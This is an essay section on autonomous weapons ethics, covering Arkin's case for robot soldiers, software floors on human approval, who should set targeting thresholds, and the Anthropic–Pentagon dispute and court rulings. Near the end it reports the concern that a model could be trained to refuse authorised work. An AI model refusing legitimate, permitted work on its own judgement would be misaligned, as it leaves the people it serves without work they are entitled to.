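Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger, exhaustion and revenge, which robots don't feel. If robots obeyed the law better than soldiers, fewer civilians would die, so armies would have a moral reason to use them. He often cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged their property unnecessarily.

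The ICRC calls this appeal to results the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons, ahead of armies' duty to protect their own troops. It is a serious challenge to the dignity argument. Suppose soldiers would kill eight civilians in a series of attacks and machines would kill five. Someone who still insists on soldiers accepts three more deaths so that humans make the decision, and it is far from obvious that the civilians at risk would agree.

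Those figures are invented, however, and nobody has real ones. The survey shows that soldiers set a low standard, but not that a robot would exceed it. A robot that never panics may still mistake a wedding for a convoy. Soldiers can also refuse a criminal plan, which Arkin's robots could do only if someone had coded the refusal beforehand. At My Lai in 1968, the American pilot Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between US troops and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing. A machine controlled by the officers who ordered that massacre would have had only the prohibitions they had left switched on.

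Arkin's comparison also leaves out a third arrangement, in which a soldier decides on each attack and software can only block it. If soldiers acting alone would kill eight civilians, and the software blocked half of the wrongful attacks, about four would die, fewer than with the machines acting alone. A person would still consider every target and be responsible for every shot. The software would sometimes block a lawful shot, which could get soldiers killed, and the arrangement doesn't work when a missile leaves the operator 6 seconds to act. For attacks on people, where there is often more time, it would achieve much of the reduction in civilian deaths that Arkin wants while keeping the human judgement and responsibility that the ICRC wants to preserve.

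### Delegating the decision to ask

Some designs let software calculate when it is worthwhile to ask a human to decide. A further objection to these designs is that whether an attack needs human judgement is itself a moral question about that attack, so leaving it to software delegates a moral decision before the operator sees anything. A supervisor could check which cases the software handles alone, but a supervisor who checks them all has taken back the whole job, and one who checks only some needs a rule for choosing them. If software applies that rule too, the same problem arises again, and so on indefinitely.

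Armies routinely let subordinates decide when to consult a superior. A colonel tells a lieutenant to call if anything looks unusual, and the lieutenant decides what is unusual. This is generally accepted because the lieutenant understands what is at stake and can be blamed for not calling. So the regress is a problem, rather than ordinary delegation, only if the earlier arguments about responsibility and understanding have some force.

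If they do have force, the obvious remedy is for a person to fix a minimum of human control that the software cannot lower. On the five-level scale for if-then rules, where a lower number means more human control, the code is a single line:

```
level = min(floor, software_choice)
```

If the floor is level 3 (approval control), the software may choose level 2, which gives the operator a larger role. If it chooses level 4, the line returns 3 and the operator must still approve.

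Whether this stops the regress depends on how the weapon detects that the floor applies. Requiring human approval for every aircraft slower than 300 metres a second works well, because radar can measure speed without any judgement about whether the aircraft is a legitimate target. If approval is required whenever civilians are present, the floor works badly, because the software has to decide whether they are present, and that is a large part of the judgement the floor was supposed to reserve for a human. This moves the delegated decision into the classifier, where it is harder to see. It is safer to tie the floor to things the weapon can measure or a person can fix in advance, such as speed, place, time and type of weapon.

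The battery may still act without human approval against aircraft faster than 300 metres a second, but a person has decided to allow this, knows which cases it covers and can answer for it. The regress ends with that person's decision, provided that they could roughly foresee what would happen in those cases. Someone who sets the minimum speed without looking at the test results has only formally approved whatever the software does.

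### Who should choose the numbers

People have to set the minimum confidence required to fire, the casualty limits, and how heavily the program weighs a wrongful shot. If nobody else sets these values, engineers will, because the program can't run without them. Engineers are the right people to say how often the classifier fails, but they have no special knowledge of a bridge's military value and no authority to decide how many villagers may die in an attack on it.

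Commanders have the knowledge and usually the authority to set the values an algorithm gives to military advantage and civilian injury, but they also want to win and may have to choose in a hurry. Lawyers can rule out values that no reasonable reading of the law allows, but many will remain. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give military advantage and civilian injury the same relative values. It expected commanders with different backgrounds to disagree in close cases too. The committee proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", which establishes whose point of view to take but gives no figure.

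Legislatures have the best claim to decide what risks a country may impose on other people in its name, and they can do it in public before a war, but they are too slow to assign a value to a particular target, such as a bridge. It would be sensible for the legislature to set minimum rules, such as human approval for any attack aimed at people, and to require a record of every number it leaves to others. Commanders would set limits for each mission that are at least as strict as those rules, and lawyers could block them. Engineers would report how each number affects the weapon's behaviour in tests. Civilians in the country under attack would have no vote on these decisions, which is one reason to put the minimum rules in a treaty as well.

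Engineers will often get a requirement such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" with no numbers. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, puts public safety first and requires engineers to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if their judgement is overruled where life is in danger. It does not cover the more common case, in which engineers are not overruled because no one has made a decision.

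In that case an engineer can at least make the choice visible. For the battery, the engineer could write to the customer that an operator with 5 seconds can engage the fast missile but caught few of the planted airliners in tests, while an operator with 20 seconds caught most of the airliners but cannot engage the missile in time. The engineer could then ask for a signed decision, and until it arrives, build the version with more human control and label it provisional. If the customer refuses to decide but still wants delivery, the engineer has good grounds to withhold approval. Refusing may not save anyone, because somebody less careful may finish the work, but it deprives the customer of an expert's signature and creates a record for any later inquiry.

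### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a new department-wide platform, and told the company to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since the law of armed conflict does not generally require a human to approve each attack, "all lawful uses" includes leaving attack decisions entirely to machines wherever the law allows it.

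In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), based the refusal on reliability. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons need do not yet exist. He added that they may prove critical to national defence, and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. Unlike the dignity argument, the stated objection would disappear if the systems improved enough and the guardrails existed. The statement contains no test results, so readers must take the company's word about its own product. The company knows that product's failures better than outsiders do, but it also gains a reputation for caution by announcing them.

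Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no wish to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The Pentagon objected to a company having a say in its decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

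Both sides said they did not want fully autonomous weapons running on Claude at present, but they disagreed about who could change that position. The Pentagon has the better claim to authority, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, "human involvement" can mean an officer who studies each target or one who switched the weapon on that morning, and Parnell's statement would bind nobody if the department changed its policy. Anthropic is like an aircraft maker that publishes a maximum load, which does not give it command of the air force. The air force can buy a different aircraft, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

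The comparison would fail if Anthropic had wanted a part in individual decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for any exception to a restriction. That arrangement would be absurd for a battery with seconds to act. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". Michael's office has a further interest in the matter because it also oversees how the Pentagon sets risk thresholds for autonomous weapons.

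On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

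The rulings also describe the restrictions differently. Lin's order treats the usage policy for military customers as a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Once the military has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Washington majority relied on the company's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model to refuse authorised work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because training can make a model refuse requests that a contract alone would not stop it from answering, and the next version may refuse more than the last. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why these tests would miss such a problem.

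Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters to engineers because a commander can plan around a stated limit but not around hidden sabotage, though both can leave the commander without a function. If the majority's reading stands, a company risks losing its Pentagon work by openly building such limits into its product, but not by keeping its doubts to itself. Engineers at rival companies seem to have recognised the problem, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

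Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

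The case is about procurement and free speech, so even a final ruling would not decide whether Claude, or any other model, is fit to control a weapon. Congress could resolve much of the dispute over weapons by setting a minimum standard itself. If a statute required human approval for attacks on people, permission for "all lawful uses" would be subject to that requirement, and a supplier would have less reason to write its own.
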